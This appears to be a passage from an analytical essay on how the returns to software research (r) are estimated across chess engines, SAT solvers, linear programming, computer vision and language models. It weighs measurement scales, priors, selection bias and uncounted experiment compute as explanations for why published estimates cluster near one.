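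The research input is also unrecorded. Published results leave out failed attempts, and the computing power used to generate the AI ideas is mostly unknown. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science from a single unreleased model, including faster ways to multiply matrices and whole numbers. That many results could come from high returns or from a huge increase in effort. Even with an r of 0.3, a thousandfold increase in total research would eventually make software eight times as efficient.

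Some of the new proofs also show limits on further improvement. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's proof that the time to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to the power 9/4 and that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Programmers can still make multiplication faster in practice, but r for this problem is now zero on Sherry and Thompson's measure.

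In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results but expected some uses to follow once people understood the ideas behind them.

### Why near one?

Plentiful ideas could explain why software has a much higher r than the economy's 0.3, but it is harder to see why they would put r near one. In the formula above, r is one only if each idea raises efficiency by the same percentage as difficulty rises from one idea to the next, and nothing in the theory links the two percentages. In Cotton-Barratt's example, each problem is 5% harder than the last. If a typical solution makes the software 5% more efficient, r is 1. If it adds 2%, r is 0.4, and if it adds 10%, r is about 2.

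Eth and Davidson can reasonably reply that they never set out to explain a cluster. They want to know whether r is above one, and a range of 1 to 4 supports their argument at least as well as a cluster near one would. On this view, the published estimates differ by a factor of four because some fields have more ideas than others, and there is no special value to explain.

This removes the puzzle about one, but it also means the estimates do little to support the theory, which would fit an r of 0.4 or 5 just as well. The theory also doesn't explain why linear programming, computer vision and reinforcement learning have nearly equal growth-rate ratios, since there is no obvious reason for three such different fields to be almost equally rich in ideas.

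## Explanation two: the measures and the statistics produce the pattern

Estimates of r may depend more on how researchers measure software than on how quickly they run out of ideas for it. Plentiful ideas don't explain why so many of the estimates lie near one. For every published value, researchers had to choose a scale for efficiency and a task on which to measure it. In four of the five fields, Erdil and colleagues also had to choose a prior, and they centred it on one.

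### The choice of scale

Suppose a solver's running time grows with the square of the problem's size. If the solver becomes four times as fast, it can handle problems twice as large in the same time. The same research has produced two doublings of speed but only one doubling of problem size, so an economist who measures size will get half the r of one who measures speed.

The Jones law gives the general rule. Let B = A^k, where k is any positive number. B grows k times as fast as A, and A equals B^(1/k), so the law becomes

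(1/B)(dB/dt) = kθ B^(−β/k) I^λ

This has the same form as before, with β/k in place of β and a different constant in front. λ has not changed, so r is now λ/(β/k), which is k times its old value. The growth-rate ratio also becomes k times as large. No data can show which scale is right, because both versions of the law predict the same history.

The estimate of r also depends on the measure of research input. If the number of chess tests per day grew as the square of the number of developers, an r of 0.83 per doubling of tests would equal about 1.65 per doubling of developers.

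A should eventually grow exponentially when research input does. This requirement rules out raw Elo points, but it can't determine k, because if A grows exponentially, so do its square and its square root. Erdil and colleagues determine k by counting the computation that better software saves.

Computation is the natural scale for software-only feedback, and the threshold is r = 1 only on this scale. Squaring A would double every r, but it would also move the threshold to 2.

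The estimate of 1.58 for reinforcement learning is based on practice data, whereas the estimates for the other fields are based on computation. If the computation a program needs grew with the square of its data, halving the data would cut the computation to a quarter, and r would be about 3.2 when measured by computation.

### Elo points and computing time

Chess rating gains have to be converted into equivalent increases in computing time. Erdil and colleagues treat a gain of ΔE Elo points as equivalent to multiplying computing time by exp(ΔE/142.987), a formula based on the Stockfish project's data on how much play improves on faster hardware. One doubling therefore corresponds to about 99 Elo points, which is 142.987 times 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

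Other estimates are lower. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize for a careful experiment on chess engines. A commenter who had run such experiments estimated that a doubling is worth about 70 points for modern engines with minutes of thinking time. Another commenter thought even 70 was on the high side.

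If a doubling of efficiency is worth 70 rating points instead of 99, each rating gain represents about 1.4 times as many doublings. This rescales the fit by k = 1.4 and leaves the rest of it unchanged, so r rises from 0.83 to about 1.17. The standard error rises in proportion, from 0.15 to 0.21, and the 90% interval becomes roughly 0.82 to 1.52. No single value of r lies within all five published intervals, but with the 70-point conversion, any value between 1.28 and 1.52 lies within all five.

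The conversion also changes with the amount of computation. According to the same commenter, a doubling adds about 300 points when an engine has very little computing time, but only about 30 after some ten more doublings. Using 300 throughout would give an r of 0.27, and using 30 would give 2.7, so any single conversion is a rough average. If extra computation adds fewer points to a strong engine than to a weak one, each point Stockfish gained recently is worth more computation than each point it gained in 2013. Allowing for this would make Stockfish's progress appear to slow less, which would probably raise r further.

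The estimate of Stockfish's efficiency gain depends heavily on how rating points are converted into efficiency. By the commenter's figure, the engine gained about 700 points in roughly eight years at constant computing power. This is a 130-fold gain in efficiency if each doubling of computing power adds 99 points, and a thousandfold gain if it adds 70.

Commenters warned that matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate rating gains, which adds another uncertainty. If the matches exaggerate gains from faster hardware as much as gains from better software, the exaggeration cancels out in the conversion. If they exaggerate only the software gains, the published r is too high.

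### Where the SAT rate came from

The published rate of progress for SAT solvers, a doubling every two years, goes back to an experiment in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020). The experiment did not measure a doubling time, but compared how much two decades of better software had helped with how much two decades of better hardware had.

They ran old and new solvers on a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 Intel Xeon server. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas from a public collection. The formulas had to be easy enough for the old solvers and old machine to have a chance, but hard enough to challenge the new ones. The table shows how many formulas each solver completed.

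| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| At least one of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 formulas on average, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. In each group, 124 formulas were solved by at least one solver. Fichte and colleagues found no clear winner, but concluded that software had mattered at least as much as hardware. They warned that the result might not hold for other formulas or solvers.

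Erdil and colleagues took this conclusion from the paper's abstract and combined it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. They reasoned that if software did at least as well as hardware, it also doubled about every two years. Over the 21 years they assign to the record, that is a gain of about 1,400-fold.

If new software on an old machine does as well as old software on a new machine, the software gain is worth about as much as the hardware gain at that level of performance. But Moore's law is a poor substitute for measuring the hardware gain. Much of the growth in components has gone into extra processor cores, and Fichte and colleagues used only solvers that run on a single core. Their new machine ran at about six times the clock speed of the old one. It also did more per clock cycle, but a total gain of over a thousandfold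 seems unlikely.

The 21-fold hardware speed-up that Koch and colleagues measured for linear programming is a better guide. That is 4.4 doublings in about twenty years, or one every 4.5 years. If SAT solvers gained as much from new hardware, and software gains matched hardware gains, the growth-rate ratio for SAT would fall from 4.17 to about 1.8. This result is approximate because the machines were not identical and SAT solvers use memory differently. It is close to the top of the range implied by Grace's figures from SAT competitions.

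The counts also hide large differences between solvers. Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp complete only three more formulas, whereas siege completed 56 more. Software progress contributed far more than hardware progress when measured against Grasp, but the two were much closer when measured against siege.

In this field, then, a crude measurement probably created the main exception to the cluster.

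### Moving targets in computer vision

Hernandez and Brown measured the 16-month doubling time for image classifiers against a fixed target, the accuracy of the 2012 classifier AlexNet.

The published r for vision uses a faster rate, taken from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published results for many classifiers. In the model, accuracy depends on training computation, the number of training images and the year, which stands in for the quality of the algorithms. They divided the effect of a year by the effect of extra computation to find how much computation a year of better algorithms is worth. This gave the nine-month doubling time.

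Replacing the nine-month figure with the 16-month figure multiplies the growth-rate ratio for vision by 9/16, which lowers it from 1.45 to about 0.82 if the number of authors grew at the same rate. The earlier finding that vision, linear programming and reinforcement learning all have ratios of about 1.5 therefore depends on the nine-month figure.

The two figures are statistically compatible. Erdil and Besiroglu give a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months for their doubling time, which corresponds to ratios between 0.5 and 3.7. That range is wider than the published 90% interval for r, 0.82 to 2.42. The model behind r allows for random variation in progress but treats the nine-month rate as exact, so the interval for r leaves out the uncertainty in that rate.

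Erdil and Besiroglu suggest two reasons for the difference. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is now an easy target. Old methods can reach it with moderately more computation but may need enormously more to match the best modern classifiers, so progress looks faster when measured against a harder target. They estimate that the computation needed to label 60% of images correctly halves every 7.7 months, compared with every 5.4 months for 84% and about every three weeks for 88%. With the same growth in authors, these rates would give ratios of about 1.7, 2.4 and 19.

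This can't be the main reason for the gap between nine and 16 months. AlexNet labels about 63% of images correctly, and Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate near that accuracy is still under eight months. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 classifier called ResNet-50, and got 17 months, almost the same as before.

The other suggested reason is that the software that runs neural networks on graphics chips has also improved. Hernandez and Brown's comparison left out these improvements because they retrained the old classifiers with modern tools. Their measurement also depends on how they trained the classifiers. When they lowered the size of the training adjustments smoothly instead of in sudden steps, the measured efficiency of the newer classifiers often rose two- to fourfold.

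Hernandez and Brown acknowledge a deeper limitation of using a fixed target. The record can start only when a program first reaches the target, so it leaves out the research that made the target reachable. They suggest that simply enlarging an earlier game-playing program until it played Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken a thousand times more computation, or more. None of that saving would appear in a record that begins with AlphaGo. They conclude that their 44-fold gain for vision may be a large underestimate.

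A fixed target does not always give a slow rate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months. They add that a fuller measure would also account for how the gains depend on scale.

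### Software made for bigger computers

Christiano asked how much of the progress in chess engines came from better software and how much from software better suited to bigger computers. Programmers design an engine for the machines they expect people to use, so a modern engine may run inefficiently on a 1995 computer, and a 1995 engine may gain little from modern hardware.

The proposed test has two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds the least computation the new engine needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task programmers designed the old engine for. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computation the old engine needs to match it. This measures the same improvement plus the adaptation to bigger machines.

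Christiano imagined a new engine that wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. The efficiency gain is 100-fold in the match on old hardware and 10,000-fold in the match on modern hardware. The second gain is the square of the first, so using it would make r twice as high.

The real numbers may be closer together, but there are signs that software adapts to the available hardware. The commenter who had benchmarked chess engines reported that Leela, which uses a neural network, gained slightly more from extra computation than traditional engines did and performed worse with very little computation. In the SAT experiment, MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new machine but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

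The measured gain from a new method can depend on the size of the problem. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 1,000n. They are equally fast when n is 1,000, but the new method is a thousand times faster when n is a million. As computers get bigger and people attempt larger problems, the measured gain keeps growing, even if nobody improves the method further.

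Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect in language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated that these models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this figure by training small models and removing improvements, such as better optimisers and activation functions, one at a time. Most of them saved less than half of the computation. Adding them all at once to an older design made training 7.9 times more efficient, while multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7.

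They then compared two designs at several sizes. The LSTM, an older network, reads text one word after another. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can process many words at once and is the basis of today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest models of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and balancing model size better against the amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with scale, and together they make up 88% of the total, counted in doublings. At a much smaller scale, the total gain could be only about twentyfold.

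A twentyfold gain is 4.3 doublings, and a 3,360-fold gain is 11.7. For the same growth in the number of researchers, r would therefore be 2.7 times higher at the large scale. Most of the extra doublings come from using existing ideas on bigger machines, but they all raise the growth-rate ratio as if researchers had produced them.

The estimate of 3,360 rests on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the leading models of 2023 had many billions. In an overview of AI software progress, Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and wants larger experiments. It also argues that better training data may explain much of the measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left 6.5-fold of the earlier estimate unexplained.

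Their argument about the choice of baseline does not depend on such precise numbers. In a hypothetical series of ever larger Transformers, every model uses the same design, called a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each word. The models' efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with that of an LSTM of matching performance, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. If research input also grew by 63% a year, the growth-rate ratio would be one with the LSTM as the baseline and zero with the ordinary Transformer.

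Epoch AI concludes that existing models of software-only feedback may overstate the returns to research, because gains they attribute to research effort depend on larger training runs. The same criticism applies to the r for computer vision, since researchers trained classifiers with far more computation at the end of that record than at the beginning. It applies less to linear programming, where Koch and colleagues ran old and new solvers on the same problems and the same processor, though the gain they measured could be different on much larger or smaller problems.

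### Selection bias

Statistical estimates like the nine-month figure have another weakness. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines the language-model study by Ho and colleagues, which treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms in any given year. But some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and they probably consider this when deciding how much data and computation to use.

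If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, their models perform well for both reasons. The statistical model doesn't include the quality of the algorithms, so it attributes the whole advantage to data and overestimates the effect of data. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is the effect of a year divided by the effect of data, so it comes out too low.

The opposite could also happen. A laboratory with excellent algorithms might stay ahead without using much data, while its rivals use more data to catch up. The statistical model would then underestimate the contribution of data and overestimate algorithmic progress. Whitfill finds both scenarios plausible.

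To see how large the error could be, Whitfill created artificial results in which algorithms improved by 45% a year. The standard method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between algorithm quality and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Errors of this size would change a growth-rate ratio by a factor of two or more in either direction, though Whitfill warns that the exact numbers depend on assumptions.

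For language models, some evidence suggests that the error overstates algorithmic progress. In controlled experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, the exponent for the effect of data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated only 0.04. Taken at face value, this difference would mean that they overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold, but Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and notes that the studies could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, who wrote the overview for Epoch AI, accepts that the criticism is potentially devastating for the study.

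Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every attempt to infer algorithmic progress from observational data. That includes the nine-month figure for vision, which comes from a similar model. The 16-month figure is much less susceptible, because Hernandez and Brown trained most of the classifiers themselves. The same is true of linear programming, where Koch and colleagues ran the solvers.

The choice of fields may also bias the estimates. Hernandez and Brown report Grace's advice to treat such measurements as optimistic, because people notice problems where progress is fast, and a good measure may help a field advance. The tasks they studied all attracted heavy investment and showed obvious progress. A field where twice as many researchers achieved very little would probably never appear in a table of r.

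### Would these errors create a cluster?

Independent errors usually scatter estimates, so they are a poor explanation for agreement between fields. Replacing the three most doubtful figures brings the estimates closer together. The estimate for chess becomes 1.17 with 70 Elo points per doubling, the one for SAT solvers becomes about 1.8 with a measured hardware speed-up, and the one for vision becomes 0.82 with the 16-month doubling time. Together with the published ratios of 1.51 for linear programming and 1.66 for reinforcement learning, these estimates range from 0.82 to about 1.8, compared with 0.83 to 3.54 for the published central estimates.

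This is weak evidence for a real cluster, because other defensible choices would spread the estimates out. The chess estimate would be 2.7 with 30 Elo points per doubling, the reinforcement learning estimate might be about 3 on a scale of computation, and the vision estimate could be almost anything if the target were near the limit of what classifiers can do. The comparison also mixes a fitted value for chess with growth-rate ratios for the other fields.

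A bias shared by every field would better explain high values. Gains that grow with scale and the preference for fast-moving fields both raise the estimates of r. If they account for much of the measured progress, the true values could be well below one, though still above the economy's 0.3. But nothing about either bias would make the estimates cluster near one in particular.

### A prior centred on one

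The prior favours a return of one because Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β the same distribution, a half-Cauchy with a median of one. The distribution covers only positive numbers and falls away so slowly that very large values remain possible. For each exponent, 90% of the probability lies between 0.078 and 12.7.

Because λ and β have the same prior, their ratio r is as likely to be above one as below it, so its prior median is exactly one. The prior for r is so wide because dividing one very uncertain number by another gives an even more uncertain result. Erdil and colleagues chose such wide priors to avoid building their own expectations into the answer.

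The difference between each growth-rate ratio and the posterior median roughly shows how far the statistical method moved the estimate. The fourth column of the table shows how much of the ratio's distance from one disappeared in the median, with distance measured in doublings.

| Field | Growth-rate ratio | Posterior median | Distance to one removed | Doublings of efficiency in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
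| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 2% | 13.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 9% | 4.4 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 11% | 10.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 82% | 3.2 |

The estimate for vision hardly moves, while the one for linear programming moves most of the way to one, probably partly because the linear programming record covers only about three doublings. Over so short a rise, a low r with a fast start can produce the same ninefold gain as a higher r with a slower start, so the data do little to narrow the prior. Linear programming also has the widest interval of the four relative to its size, and vision, with the longest rise, has the narrowest. But the length of the rise can't be the whole reason, since reinforcement learning has only slightly more doublings than linear programming and its estimate moved far less.

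The estimate closest to one, 1.08 for linear programming, depends more on the statistical method than any other figure in the table does.

### The assumption of steady growth

Erdil and colleagues also needed a prior for θ, which sets the overall pace of progress. The value of θ depends on the units of time, efficiency and research input, so they needed a natural pace to compare it with and could not simply centre the prior on one.

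For every combination of λ and β, they set the prior so that efficiency would typically start out growing at about its steady-state rate, which is r times the growth rate of research input. If research input grew by 7% a year, efficiency would typically start out growing at about 7% a year in a field with an r of 1 and 14% in a field with an r of 2. They justified this by saying that efficiency and research input grow exponentially together in many fields.

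This assumption builds the growth-rate ratio into the analysis from the start. If fields typically grow at r times the rate of their research input, then observing growth at 1.5 times that rate favours an r near 1.5. Three of the posterior medians are therefore not independent evidence that the growth-rate ratios are right, even though they are close to them. In chess, where there were enough data to fit the law without this assumption, the estimated r was about a third of the ratio.

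The assumption can also lower an estimate. If efficiency grows much more slowly than the assumed starting pace, the method tends to count part of the shortfall as diminishing returns and so gives a smaller r. Erdil and colleagues call this choice quite significant and say that even their wide priors were less harmless than one might hope. They do not report how the results change under a different assumption, so we can't tell how much of the movement in the linear programming estimate comes from the assumed starting pace and how much from the priors on λ and β.

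The choice of scale also matters here. Replacing A with A² halves β, so a prior median of one for β means something different on each scale. If Erdil and colleagues had squared their measure of efficiency and kept the same priors, they would have favoured an r of 0.5 on the scale they actually used.

### How much the prior can explain

Defenders of the estimates can reasonably reply that all four growth-rate ratios were above one before any prior entered the calculation, with the lowest at 1.45. A prior centred on one can make such values smaller, but it doesn't explain why they are above one. If anything, the published medians understate how far the measured ratios are above one.

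The prior also did not bring the four fields' estimates closer together. The highest growth-rate ratio is 2.9 times the lowest, while the highest posterior median is 3.3 times the lowest. The estimate for linear programming moved closer to one, but away from those for vision and reinforcement learning, whose growth-rate ratios had been nearly the same as its own.

The prior therefore explains why the estimate for linear programming is 1.08 instead of 1.51, and it explains a small part of the other three estimates. It doesn't affect the chess estimate, because Erdil and colleagues used no prior there. The values above one come from the growth rates, which depend on how researchers measured efficiency and what they counted as research.

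## Explanation three: part of the research input is not counted

Much of the work that improves software never appears in an author count. Many engineers don't publish, researchers borrow ideas from other fields, and nearly everyone needs computers to test ideas. Leaving out a constant share of the effort has no effect on r, so the published values are not necessarily too high just because the true effort was larger than the measured effort.

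Suppose published authors have always made up a tenth of the people who work on linear programming. The true input is then ten times the measured input in every year, so both double over the same periods, and efficiency doubles the same number of times per doubling of input whichever measure is used. Using the true input in the Jones law lowers θ to offset the factor of ten but leaves λ and β unchanged.

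An omission changes r only if the missing input grows at a different rate from the measured input. Let g_M be the growth rate of the measured input and g_I the growth rate of the whole input. In a steady state the true r is g_A/g_I, while the published ratio is g_A/g_M, so

published ratio ÷ true r = g_I/g_M

The published ratio is too high if the missing part of the input grows faster than the measured part, because the growth rate of the whole input (g_I) is then larger than that of the measured part (g_M), and too low if the missing part grows more slowly. For example, if the measured part is the number of authors and grows by 7% a year while the whole input grows by 14%, the published ratio is twice the true r.

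### Experiment compute

Experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, is a likely candidate for an uncounted input that grows fast. Erdil and colleagues give it as an example of what a count of researchers can miss.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research effort as a combination of experiment compute, K, and labour, L. The simplest version of their formula is

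I = K^w L^(1−w)

where w is a weight between zero and one. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

g_I = w g_K + (1−w) g_L

So the growth rate of research input is a weighted average of the growth rates of compute and labour.

The table below illustrates the effect on the growth-rate ratios. It assumes that experiment compute grew at 0.35 a year in every field, the rate at which hardware improves if it doubles every two years. The table's figures are not estimates, because no record exists of how much computing researchers in these fields used. The compute weight of one half is arbitrary. The compute weight of 0.3 follows *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which gives labour a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for around 70% of research spending.

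| Field | Published ratio | Ratio if compute has weight 0.3 | Ratio if compute has weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 2.12 | 1.60 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.78 | 1.88 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.68 | 1.87 |

The ratios for the two kinds of solver fall by about half or more, because their author counts grew by only 7 or 8% a year. The ratios for vision and reinforcement learning rise, because their author counts grew faster than 0.35 a year. With equal weights, linear programming replaces SAT solvers as an exception.

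These results are sensitive to the assumed growth in compute. Koch and colleagues measured a 21-fold hardware speed-up over about twenty years, which is a growth rate of only 0.15 a year. At that rate, and with equal weights, the ratio for linear programming would be about 1.0 instead of 0.52. In vision, researchers probably bought more computers as well as better ones. If their experiment compute grew by 1.3 a year, the ratio for vision would fall to about 0.95.

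That figure of 1.3 is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of the yearly growth rate of OpenAI's computing between 2022 and 2025. They estimate that its staff grew by 0.85 a year and that language-model efficiency grew by 1.1. They gave compute a weight of about two thirds, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending. Research input therefore grew by about 1.15 a year, and the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is 0.96. Counting only staff would have given a ratio of 1.3, so in this case whether the ratio is above or below one depends on which inputs are counted.

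A fixed weight also assumes that researchers can partly make up for scarce computing by thinking harder, and that more computing can partly make up for less of their work. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far this is true at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated that research compute per employee rises by about 2.58% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Economists call this ratio the elasticity of substitution, and a value above one means that each input can readily replace the other.

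Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest systems. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. Both results rest on the same 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu don't say which model is right. They also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute.

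The growth rate of the combined input moves towards that of the faster-growing input if compute easily replaces labour, and stays close to that of the slower one if compute hardly replaces labour at all. With hardware growing at 0.35 a year, the ratio for linear programming could therefore be anywhere between about 0.3 and 1.5.

Under the second model, leaving out compute also does not necessarily make r too high. If each experiment has to grow as fast as the computing available, researchers can run no more experiments than before, so the missing input would not be growing. Giving it half the weight would double every ratio based on author counts, raising the one for vision to 2.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still says that experiment compute may be a strong complement to research labour, and leaves a full accounting to future work.

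Chess has the opposite omission, because the count of Fishtest tests measures experiments directly but leaves out the developers who think of the changes. If the number of developers grew more slowly than the number of tests, the published values for chess are too low. The count also gives every test equal weight, however much computing it used.

### Software and hardware improve at similar rates

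Software has often improved about as fast as hardware, which is one reason to count hardware as part of the research input. Grace found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Hanson estimated that algorithms and hardware improve at rates within a factor of two of each other. He thought this coincidence needed explaining, because huge companies design chips through closely coordinated research, while many small groups of programmers develop algorithms and copy one another.

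In one of Hanson's examples, a production-planning task ran 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better software a factor of about 43,000. In another, 25 years of progress in solving large systems of equations brought a gain of 10,000 times from hardware and one million times from software. Hanson also quoted findings on chess, Go and physics simulations from a draft of Grace's report, so the two sources are not fully independent.

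Two growth rates that differ by a factor of two also match only loosely. Over twenty years, hardware that doubles in speed every two years becomes about a thousand times faster, while software that improves at half that rate becomes 32 times faster.

Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on the 2024 estimates with Erdil and Ho, made a similar argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that traditional software improves by about 30% a year, which roughly matches Moore's law, and that AI software began improving faster when researchers started to scale up computing for deep learning. Sherry and Thompson found a median close to 30% for inputs of a billion items, but only 6% for inputs of a thousand. The published rate for SAT solvers can't support the argument, because Erdil and colleagues took that rate from Moore's law.

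Unlike the theory of plentiful ideas, this parallel could explain why values of r might lie near one. If experiment compute were the whole research input, the growth-rate ratio would be software's growth rate divided by hardware's. Grace's range would give ratios between 0.5 and 1, and Hanson's two examples would give about 1.5. But the published ratios are based on authors and tests, not hardware, so the parallel can't directly account for them.

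Hanson considered four explanations for the parallel: digital technologies may all improve quickly, better programming tools may help both fields, better algorithms may drive chip design, or better hardware may let programmers explore more ideas. Hanson found the last most plausible. It implies that algorithms running one step at a time should improve more slowly once single processors stop getting much faster, while algorithms that spread work over many processors should keep improving. Later records loosely fit this prediction. Linear programming solvers gained much less after 2001 than before, while image classifiers, which run on highly parallel chips, improved quickly. But the slowdown in linear programming could also mean that the field was running out of ideas.

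Hanson later suggested that programmers may also have already known of better algorithms that were no use on small machines. Software would then appear to improve whenever computers did, without any new research. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in language models. It makes r too high by inflating efficiency growth, not by leaving out input. Growing demand for computing may also fund both chip and software research, in which case neither needs to cause the other.

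Besiroglu offered more direct evidence that computing power matters. New algorithms tend to come from laboratories with a lot of hardware, and several of the most important ones, including the Transformer, were designed to make better use of it. Patel replied that two trends can rise together without one causing the other, and pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less computing power. Erdil answered that one would expect this if research needs both good judgement and computing power, since a shortage of either can hold a laboratory back.

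Patel also described an informal survey by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Researchers said that with a thirtieth of their computing power they would still make about a third of their usual progress. This makes λw about 0.32 in the weighted formula, so the weight of compute, w, is about a third if λ is 1 and about two thirds if λ is 0.5. Erdil objected that a researcher who loses computing power can still use ideas from others who kept theirs. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has thirty times less computing power, so the survey probably understates the weight.

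In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls the evidence for a compute bottleneck shaky, though suggestive.

### Computing power in chess and Go

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measures how closely performance has followed computing power in five areas, including chess and Go. For chess, it uses programs from 1957 to 2019, with ratings from games against people until 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. It measures their computing power in positions examined per second. For Go, it uses programs since 1990 and measures computing power in arithmetic operations per second.

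They then fitted a straight line between Elo rating and the logarithm of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings in chess and 49% in Go.

Chess programs improved and computers got faster over the same decades, so a straight-line fit attributes much of the shared rise to computing power. The 88% therefore does not mean that hardware caused 88% of the progress in chess. By the fitted line, growth in computing power would explain about 34 of the 38 points that chess programs gained each year. Grace credited hardware with only about half of the progress in both games, though the chess estimates were very noisy. Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of hardware, since better-written code can examine more positions on the same machine.

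Thompson and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. If computing power drives performance, larger increases in computing power should go with larger increases in rating. In Go, ratings rose 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power. In chess the figure fell to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing power explained only 3% of the variation. They note that the test is demanding, because programmers may need time to exploit new hardware.

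The larger problem is that the study measures computing power used to play, not computing power used for research. A faster machine lets the same engine look further ahead and win more games. The efficiency measure in the Jones law already removes this gain, so the study can't show that faster computers helped anyone write better chess or Go programs.

The growth in computing power of the machines used in competition gives a rough idea of how fast experiment compute might have grown, if developers tested their programs on similar machines. That computing power grew by 38% a year in chess, a logarithmic rate of 0.32, which is close to the 0.35 in the illustration. In Go, it nearly doubled every year.

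### Ideas from other fields

Ho and Whitfill argue that some omissions make the published values too low. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers. Computer vision researchers did much to develop this technique, but a count of papers on language would miss their work. A count of staff and computers at AI companies would also miss academic research.

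The direction of the error depends on growth rates, as before. Ho and Whitfill think researcher numbers and computing have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. Including universities would therefore lower the growth rate of input and raise r.

They acknowledge a counterargument, that ideas from outside the largest companies may be less useful because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the biggest systems. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes research that supports this. Josephson's team found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and confirm. If so, universities with few computers probably contribute less to those improvements than one would expect from their number of researchers.

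Economists have to decide whose work to count as research input. Erdil and colleagues note that for a chess engine, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who researches game-playing programs. The choice matters most when a field is new, because a narrow count starts from a small base and can grow much faster than a broad one.

The effect could be large in computer vision, where the number of authors grew about 600-fold. As a hypothetical example, if that number rose from 100 to 60,000 while useful work in neighbouring fields rose from the equivalent of 3,000 researchers to 6,000, the total would have grown only 21-fold, from 3,100 to 66,000. Counting the outside work would then raise the growth-rate ratio from 1.45 to about 3.0. The effect would fade as the field grew, because outsiders' share of the total would fall from 97% to 9%.

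Linear programming and SAT solving were already established fields when their records began, so a narrow count is less likely to exaggerate the growth of their research input. Vision and linear programming have similar ratios, but the vision count comes from a very young field, and a broader count would probably make the two ratios differ more.

Head counts can also exaggerate the growth of input if newcomers get less done than experienced researchers, which would again make the published r too low. This is most likely in a field that expands 600-fold in a decade.

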